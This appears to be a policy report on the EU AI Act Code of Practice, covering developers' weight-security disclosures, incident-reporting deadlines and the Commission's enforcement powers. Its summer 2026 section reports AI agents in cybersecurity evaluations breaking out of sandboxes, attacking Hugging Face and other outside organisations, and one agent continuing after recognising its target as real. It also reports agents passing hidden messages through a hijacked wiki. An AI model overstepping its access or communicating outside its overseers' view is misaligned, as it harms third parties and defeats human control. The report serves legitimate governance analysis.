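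METR made this section stricter in November. The August version mentioned SL3 and SL4 only as examples of industry best practice. The November version makes SL3 the minimum for any model at least as capable as the best open-weight models, with SL4 or SL5 to follow if the developer's models become more dangerous. The August version, like the Code, called for independent experts if the company's own expertise was inadequate. The November version drops that condition and commits the developer to seeking outside assurance on seven points, including physical access, insider threats and the ability to detect an intrusion.

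Even so, METR does not consider the document state of the art or believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A real framework that leaves out the attackers, the level of protection, the plans for more dangerous models or the outside checks therefore falls short of a fairly modest example.

### What the signatories published

Anthropic gave its most detailed account of security before the final Code existed. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the model weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure the Code suggested two months later. Anthropic admitted in its report that the first version of these protections would almost certainly be imperfect.

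Anthropic's published security standard did not become stricter in the first months of the duties. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared companies' security policies with the Code and recorded that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was under the same ASL-3 standard as Opus 4. That standard excluded some insiders whom every signatory's Security Goal has to cover. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a broader Goal, but the public standard does not include one.

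In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, that covers protecting model weights and responding to incidents. Anthropic described much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

OpenAI changed its public documents more visibly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. OpenAI announced it as a document about specific regulatory obligations, unlike the broader Preparedness Framework, which remains in force.

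The security measures in the new document come under four headings, which match the last four parts of the Code's Appendix 4 in the same order and nearly the same words:

- **Weights:** encryption in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and inspections of the buildings that house the servers.
- **Interfaces:** access for authorised staff only, with regular reviews and limits on the rate of use.
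- **Insiders:** screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and sandboxes that restrict a model's outgoing connections by default.
- **Assurance:** red-teaming, penetration tests, and audits under SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001.

The last two are common business standards. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification attests that a company manages information security systematically. Both involve outside review, but neither requires a company to show that it could stop a particular class of attacker.

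OpenAI's public summary names no attacker. It sets three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does not link higher tiers to stronger security. It also does not mention a registry of every copy of the weights, confidential computing, or checks for tampering with training data, all of which appear in Appendix 4. OpenAI calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive", and the full Framework that it must give the AI Office may contain the missing items. On METR's checklist, the public summary does well on outside checks and poorly on everything else.

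The document also makes a European company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance with the Code, and that company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if an annual assessment finds that it has not adhered to the Code.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had strengthened safety and security in line with EU rules. The post mentions security as a topic of the new framework but gives no details about protecting weights. Its extended example on cybersecurity covers a different problem, how OpenAI gives defenders access to powerful models while limiting misuse.

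Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The framework matches dangerous abilities with RAND's security levels. Google recommends SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research.

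SL2 is below what the Code requires, since every Security Goal must cover roughly the same attackers as SL3. Google presents its levels as recommendations for the whole field, so its own security may well be stronger. But anyone relying on the published framework would think that a model useful for cyberattacks needs less protection than Google has promised the AI Office.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework dates from February 2025, so it cannot have been a response to the final Code. In it, Microsoft promises that security for high-risk models will protect against most cybercrime groups and insiders, a standard close to RAND's SL3. It also describes restricted access, layered defences and simulated attempts to steal weights, with outside testers where appropriate.

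xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after signing the safety and security chapter. It says that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker, but gives outsiders little with which to check this. The company had described the attacker in the same way in a draft that February, before it signed anything.

### What Meta published without signing

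Meta is the best available comparison because it builds similar models and has the same legal duties as the signatories but did not sign the Code. If signing had a large effect on security documents, Meta's should have fallen behind the signatories' after July 2025.

Meta caught up in some respects. In April 2026 it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a version that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called "significantly updated and more rigorous". Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta publishes a preparedness report for each frontier model release, open or closed, that includes an overview of how it protects the weights. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises such an overview as directly in the documents described above.

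Meta's security promises are vague. Meta applies a "baseline of controls" against internal and external attackers, but does not list the controls or say how capable the attackers might be. Models that reach its "high" risk threshold get "heightened access controls" and further protection. At the "critical" threshold, where theft would be most dangerous, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

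The new text is less specific than the old one about access to weights. In version 1.1 of its earlier framework, Meta allowed only a small number of experts to access critical-risk models and only a core research team to access high-risk models. The 2026 version leaves these limits to be set by protocols that senior managers oversee.

Meta kept its promise to publish reports. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 runs to more than 150 pages, of which one covers security practices, according to the contents page. Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined the model's behaviour, including how often it recognised that it was being tested, but this did not check whether anyone could steal the weights.

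In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covered the security of model weights in two sentences. Meta described its strategy as "multi-pronged" and "lifecycle-driven" and said it rested on the same pillars as in April. Yet while Meta had judged the cybersecurity risk of the first Muse Spark "moderate or lower", it could not rule out "high" risk for version 1.1 before safeguards were applied.

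Those safeguards include filters and monitoring on Meta's own servers, which would not restrain someone who stole the weights. Meta's conclusion that the safeguards brought the remaining risk back to "moderate or lower" therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, and the report offers less on that subject than on any other.

| Company | Attackers named | Measures and outside checks disclosed | Main documents |
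|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (signed) | Sophisticated non-state attackers, with some insiders excluded | More than 100 controls; its standard also calls for audits | ASL-3 report, May 2025; compliance framework, December 2025 |
| OpenAI (signed) | None | Controls under four of the Code's headings; outside tests and audits | Governance framework, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (signed) | Those covered by RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | A recommended security level for each dangerous ability | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
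| Microsoft (signed) | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Restricted access, layered defences, simulated theft with outsiders where appropriate | Framework, February 2025 |
| xAI (signed one chapter) | Motivated non-state attackers | A general assurance | Framework, August 2025 |
| Meta (did not sign) | Internal and external attackers, otherwise undefined | A baseline of controls, tighter for riskier models | Version 2, April 2026; model reports, April and July 2026 |

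Whether a company signed the code does not explain the pattern in the table. OpenAI discloses more measures than Meta but is no clearer about attackers, and Anthropic published the most informative security document before the code was open for signature. None of the six companies promises in these documents to stop a determined attack by a leading intelligence service. Google comes closest by recommending SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

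### Studies of practice against the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) provides the best baseline, from just before the duties began. For each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, Stelling, Yang and colleagues looked for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

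This supports the companies' claim that much of the Code described what they already did. It is weaker evidence about security, because the headline result covers all the measures together. A relevant passage is also a low standard, because a company can promise "strong access controls" without showing that it meets a measure on access. Stelling and colleagues cautioned that their report did not indicate legal compliance.

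In a later study of the documents' quality, Stelling and other researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best features of all twelve would have reached only 52%. This is compatible with the earlier result, since many companies had written something about most of the Code's subjects but few had written anything precise enough for an outsider to hold them to.

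METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, which allows a rough comparison between signatories and others. It identifies the security of model weights as one of the elements those policies share. Six of the twelve companies signed the whole Code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and G42 did not sign. Mistral signed the whole Code but is not on the list. Companies evidently decided separately whether to publish a safety policy and whether to sign the Code.

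In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' documents with the Code's measures. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. All the developers with listed frameworks were American, including Meta, which had not signed the Code, and the three without were Chinese.

All of these studies measure documents, so a company with excellent defences would score badly if it disclosed little, and one with weak security might score well if its documents were well written.

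### California's law as a rival explanation

In September 2025, less than two months after the EU duties began, California adopted SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced AI models. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, describes SB 53 as a lighter and more flexible law that lets companies fill in its requirements as best practices develop. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to Meta as well as to the Code's signatories.

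SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. One clause, which METR quotes in its example document, covers the practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The developer chooses these practices but can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not follow its published framework. The Code has stricter security requirements than SB 53 but much weaker publication requirements.

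California's SB 53 therefore better explains why companies published frameworks at all. Anthropic released its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The list of risks in Anthropic's announcement also omits large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess.

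OpenAI's framework draws on both laws. Its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage comes from SB 53, as does the reference to murder, assault, extortion and theft in its definition of loss of control. Its inclusion of manipulation and its four security headings come from the Code. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, and OpenAI had dropped it from its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025. This is the strongest evidence from the year that the Code changed something in a company's security documents. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI published the framework more than four months after SB 53 took effect and less than three months before the Commission's powers began.

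Meta refused to sign the Code, but its 2026 framework seems to borrow some of the Code's language. Parts of the framework match California's rules instead. It applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold and ten times the EU's, and it promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from using Meta's models internally, which California also requires. But Meta will reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework's "adequacy" or the company's "adherence" to it "has been materially undermined". METR's example document, which is drawn mainly from the Code, uses nearly the same test. Perhaps Meta borrowed the language because the AI Act binds it anyway and the Code is the easiest guide to what the AI Office expects.

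Similar wording in a law and a company's policy can mislead, because the wording may have started in the policy. The Code's drafters drew on frameworks that companies had already written, and Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did.

### Other reasons to protect the weights

Before either law, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks that would cover security. That is why so many frameworks existed by early 2025, before the drafters had finished the Code.

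Commercial interest would lead companies to spend on security whether or not they signed the Code. The weights of a leading model are among a company's most valuable assets, and business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they hand over data. OpenAI's security programme covers training data and customer data as well as weights, although the drafters had narrowed the Code's specific protections to weights alone. A company trying only to satisfy the AI Office would not need to cover so much.

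Commercial interest may also explain Meta's new attention to weight security. Unlike the weights of its Llama models, Muse Spark's weights are private, and a thief would be taking something Meta sells access to.

Companies had good reason to fear theft, too. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology. Also in 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Neither case involved model weights, but both would have worried a security team more than an EU deadline.

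SB 53 adds less to this fear than it seems to. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company might have nothing to report to California under that definition.

These explanations make it hard to credit the Code with better security controls. Encryption, staff screening and two-person approval are ordinary practice for valuable secrets, and no public document shows that a company adopted any of them because of the Code. The Code's effect on companies' documents is easier to see, especially at OpenAI, but reorganising a list of existing measures under the Code's headings takes little effort and does not prevent theft.

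Law may still matter by keeping companies from weakening their commitments. Anthropic argued that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning theirs as models improve and competition grows, and the Code could do the same for security. A company would find it harder to drop measures it has described to the AI Office than a promise in a blog post. If so, the Code's main effect would be to prevent cuts to security measures, which comparing documents from before and after July 2025 could not reveal.

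### What only the AI Office can compare

The Model Reports could settle more of this, but they are confidential. OpenAI says it documents its risk assessments and mitigations in these reports and publishes details in the "system cards" that accompany new models. But a system card does not have to include the Model Report's argument about security.

A reader therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI plans for an attack by a foreign state, whether Anthropic has extended its protection to the insiders it once excluded, or whether Google's Goal is stricter than SL2. Outsiders cannot see improvements either. If a company told the AI Office in September 2025 that it did not use confidential computing and reported in June 2026 that it did, they would not know about the change or that the Code might have caused it.

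Microsoft's framework already describes attackers in general terms, and other companies could describe their Security Goals the same way. The AI Office could publish anonymous totals, such as how many signatories plan for attacks by states or have had an outside security review. Either step would allow a better test of the Code than counting phrases in public frameworks.

Even the AI Office had an incomplete view that year. It could compare what companies told it, ask questions and point out gaps. But a Model Report is the company's own account of its defences, and officials could not yet demand the evidence behind it.

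## Summer 2026: incidents test the security and reporting duties

On 21 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission's powers began, outsiders got their first good evidence of how well a leading company contained its models. By 5 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models under test had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The Code's drafters had worried less about this than about people breaking in to steal a model.

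All these break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a company measures how well a model can hack. The models ran as agents, working through many steps towards a goal with little human direction, and the companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

### The break-ins and the wiki

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test they were taking. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. A version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

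OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, the earliest incidents dating from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration in a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, gave them one. In the worst case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 and an internal research model caused the other two incidents. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

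In a similar case, Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had compromised an outside organisation. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) in the United States identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing firm that Anthropic had also used. A mistake by one testing firm can therefore affect every company that relies on it.

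The last case didn't come to light until September. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found the roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, the field's term for a model acting against its developer's intentions.

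### Does a breakout without stolen weights breach the Code?

Commitment 6 of the Code covers the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model running on its developer's servers can attack another company while its weights stay there, because only its commands travel over the internet. OpenAI's account of what its agents took from Hugging Face lists credentials, code and data, but none of OpenAI's own weights. Anthropic said none of its models had exfiltrated itself.

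Appendix 4 requires sandboxes, but their stated purpose is to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. A sandbox that is open to the internet but has no route to the stored weights could serve that purpose while leaving third parties exposed. Anthropic could make roughly this argument, since it said its evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

OpenAI would find the argument harder to make because its agents also attacked its own research network, gaining administrator control of a cluster of its computers on 19 July. Samwald and colleagues count hostile operations by AI models as insider threats, and their definition of exfiltration includes "access" to weights. A sandbox that lets a model take over the surrounding network is poor protection against a model that tries to reach its weights, even if these agents never tried. OpenAI could reply that the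 operations were not "hostile" because the agents only wanted to pass a test, but security is not adequate if it depends on the intruder's motives. The attack on OpenAI's own network is therefore better evidence of a failure under Commitment 6 than the attack on Hugging Face.

Commitment 5 fits the harm to outsiders better. It requires safety measures that keep systemic risks acceptable, such as monitoring a model's outputs or changing its behaviour through training. Two of the Code's four named risks are relevant: cyberattacks, and people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI said the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic said those on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both companies had left these safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

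The Code calls for tests of model versions with few safeguards. It also requires signatories to secure these evaluations, but the danger it mentions is to "model security". The drafters evidently thought more about weights leaking during a test than about the model attacking a third party. None of the example safety measures under Commitment 5 mentions isolating a test from the internet or monitoring it as it runs.

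A single break-in does not prove a breach of Commitment 5, because the Code requires signatories to keep risks acceptable, not to eliminate them. OpenAI's conduct just before the Hugging Face intrusion is more damaging. On 5 July its staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI applied fixes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI would have to explain how it determined this in two days.

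The wiki is a weaker case. It is a warning about one of the named risks, because agents that communicate outside their developer's view are harder to control. But systemic risks are large-scale by definition, and a few thousand messages a week on an abandoned website caused no harm on that scale.

### What Commitment 9 requires

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines depend on what the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to.

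| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and a quick warning can protect other organisations.

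The initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence of its role. It must also describe the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A company that lacks some of this information can record the gap and file anyway. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any failure of safeguards, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

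A recital in the chapter states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, to make companies less reluctant to report. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years.

The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in 2025 that the Code left the criteria for reporting unclear. They are unclear because the Code and the AI Act define serious incidents differently. The Act lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act does not mention, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two conflict.

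A company could therefore argue that it has to report only break-ins that also cause one of the harms in the Act. This argument is weak for a signatory, because the five-day deadline would then almost never apply. It is stronger for Meta, which never accepted the Code's deadlines and only has to report "without undue delay" under the Act.

### The five-day rule applied to Hugging Face

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
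|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI finds that agents control one of its internal systems |
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its models to the intrusion |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 | An initial report is due, counting from 20 July |

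The five-day reporting period starts when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough to start it. If the period had started when the intrusion ended, OpenAI's report would have been due on 18 July, two days before the company connected its model to the breach.

Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July did not start the reporting period either. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The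 report was therefore due by 25 July. That was a Saturday, but the Code uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere, so weekends seem to count.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came well within five days, but a public statement does not replace a report to the AI Office. The announcement also left out information that an initial report should contain. The Record noted that OpenAI did not say what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside. If OpenAI filed an initial report on 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August, four days before it published its technical report.

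The reporting period arguably began earlier. OpenAI knew on 5 July that the agents had taken over an internal system. If that takeover was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should have reported it by 10 July, the day before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. A report might not have prevented the intrusion, but OpenAI would have had to describe the chain of events and its response just as it was restarting the tests.

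OpenAI could argue that the takeover was a near miss, for which the Code sets no reporting deadline. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The argument is reasonable for the events of 5 July alone, since OpenAI then knew only of damage to its own systems. Earlier events make it less convincing. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access around that time. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were communicating through an internal system, and the staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

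OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communications. The Code does not specify whether a company "becomes aware" of something when an engineer sees it or when a manager does. If only a manager's knowledge counts, a company where warnings reach managers slowly gets more time to report.

The rule has another weakness, because the deadline starts only when a company notices an incident. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so an initial report on any that qualified would have been due on 29 July. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents were about three months old, but no deadline had started because nobody at Anthropic had noticed them before the review, which took only a day to find them.

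Measure 9.1 should prevent companies from benefiting when they fail to look for incidents. It requires signatories to track information about serious incidents, but the sources it names are mostly external, such as police reports, news, social media and research papers. It does not name the logs of a company's own tests, where Anthropic found all three of its incidents.

### What OpenAI filed and what remains unknown

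In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about the German wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. According to The Next Web, Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company acknowledged it publicly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the report was late without knowing both when OpenAI learned of the incident and when it filed the report.

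Neither side has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have treated the takeover of the wiki as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, or as possible harm to property, which must be reported within fifteen. It may also have reported the incident as a precaution. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, but the contents of OpenAI's report are confidential. Regnier said only that such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

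It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. OpenAI's public disclosure and its July updates mention contact with Hugging Face, with the maker of the flawed software and with other affected services, but no report to the AI Office. OpenAI may have filed one without mentioning it. The Next Web describes the wiki report as the first serious incident report of the new enforcement era. If so, OpenAI filed no such report on Hugging Face between 2 August and the wiki filing, but it could have done so in July.

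These disclosures are weak evidence that the prospect of enforcement made companies more open. Hugging Face had already told the police and the public about the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Outside researchers had found the agents' posts on the wiki. Anthropic's disclosure is a better test, because the two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything and the company could have stayed silent. It published its findings three days before the Commission's powers began, but it attributed its review to OpenAI's disclosure and did not mention EU law. Meta, which had not signed the Code, disclosed its incident within a week of Anthropic. Competitors' example explains this sequence at least as well as the Code does.

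### Does the law cover a model that is not on the market?

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exclusion. Küsters, of the European think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release.

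Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers have made the same argument about the research exemption. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, is more cautious. It finds the same obstacle in the Act's definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market, but also substantial room for interpretation in how the duties apply to tests before release.

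OpenAI has a strong argument that the Article 2(8) exclusion covers its research model. The usual reply is that the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". But that wording implies that the model reaches the market at some point, and OpenAI says it never intended to release this one. A voluntary code also cannot extend an EU law. The lifecycle wording is more useful against a company whose model breaks out during testing and goes on sale a month later, though the company could still say that Article 2(8) exempted the test when it took place.

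Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", a term the Act uses for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. Although OpenAI's test ended up inside another company's servers, OpenAI was trying to contain it, so the exception probably does not apply.

A better argument depends on whether the research model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already on sale. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the two models share a run, the Commission could treat the research model as another version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption would no longer protect it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves the question open, but the AI Office could settle it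 by asking OpenAI.

The strongest argument for applying the duties is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that OpenAI must secure the model and report serious incidents because it is a released product available in Europe. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took a direct part in the breach, executing code on one of Hugging Face's production servers and copying rows from a private dataset.

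For systemic risk, the Code's glossary defines "model" to include versions of the most advanced models with few or no safeguards. This largely answers a possible objection from OpenAI that the public never had access to the version in the test, which lacked the usual safeguards. Commitment 9 also covers a model's indirect involvement, which matters if OpenAI stresses that the research model caused most of the damage.

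The argument works only if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by the time of the intrusion, which remains uncertain. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, the duty to report its role would also have brought the research model to the AI Office's attention, because OpenAI could not describe the chain of events without mentioning it.

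The same question of timing arises for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and for Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, the month before its disclosure. Meta can invoke Article 2(8) if the test took place before the release, but the Act applies if it took place afterwards, even though the harm to the organisation whose systems the model entered is the same.

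The AI Office could also learn about an unreleased model through Measure 7.6 of the Code, which can oblige a signatory to update a model's report after an incident involving a "similar model". A break-in led by OpenAI's research model could therefore require an updated report on GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the research model is exempt. OpenAI might argue that the research model was too capable to count as similar. This route is also slow, because the company need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

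Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance, how companies should report incidents from tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. For now, the Commission is acting as if its powers cover at least some testing, since, according to Constantin, it asks in its first requests for information whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It may soon have to defend that position. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December 2026 or January 2027, and both companies would have good reason to start their defence with Article 2(8).

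## August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers begin

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in but could not compel an answer. From that day it could demand documents, test models, require changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. The Commission formally holds these powers, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains.

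### The steps of the pyramid

The powers come close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described, with persuasion at the base and severe sanctions at the top.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | The company's main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | At any time | No fine for declining to talk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess whether the company complies | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
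| Model evaluation (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Prior consultation of the AI Board, and a right to object to outside experts |
| Required measures (Article 93) | If necessary and appropriate; some measures need an evaluation first | A hearing, except in urgent cases |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | If necessary and appropriate | A hearing, except in urgent cases |
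| Fine (Article 101) | After finding an intentional or negligent breach | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, full court review of the amount |

The law lets the Commission skip or reorder these steps, with two exceptions. It can carry out an evaluation to check compliance only after a request for information has failed to settle the matter, and it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation. It can fine a company without first requiring any measures, and dialogue is always optional.

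Before taking a formal step, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a company. The dialogue before an evaluation is the most useful for security because the European Commission's *Article 92* lists the company's internal safeguards and procedures among the topics for discussion. A company that refused to talk would not break any rule that carries a fine, but it could expect a formal request soon afterwards.

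Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company for the documents the Act already obliges it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. For security, that could include records of who has accessed the model weights, the results of simulated break-ins, or a timeline of an incident. The Act sets no minimum period for replying, although a company can ask for an extension if it gives reasons. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

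The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may extend to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may match the access that the company's own employees have.

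The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt any of these steps. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, which means at least 31 of the 60. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the Commission must inform the AI Board before acting on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a company a request for information.

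Article 93 goes further, letting the Commission "request" that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the wording, a company that ignores such a request can be fined. If a company offers its own commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

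Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives manufacturers. The Commission must state its grounds, explain how to appeal, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

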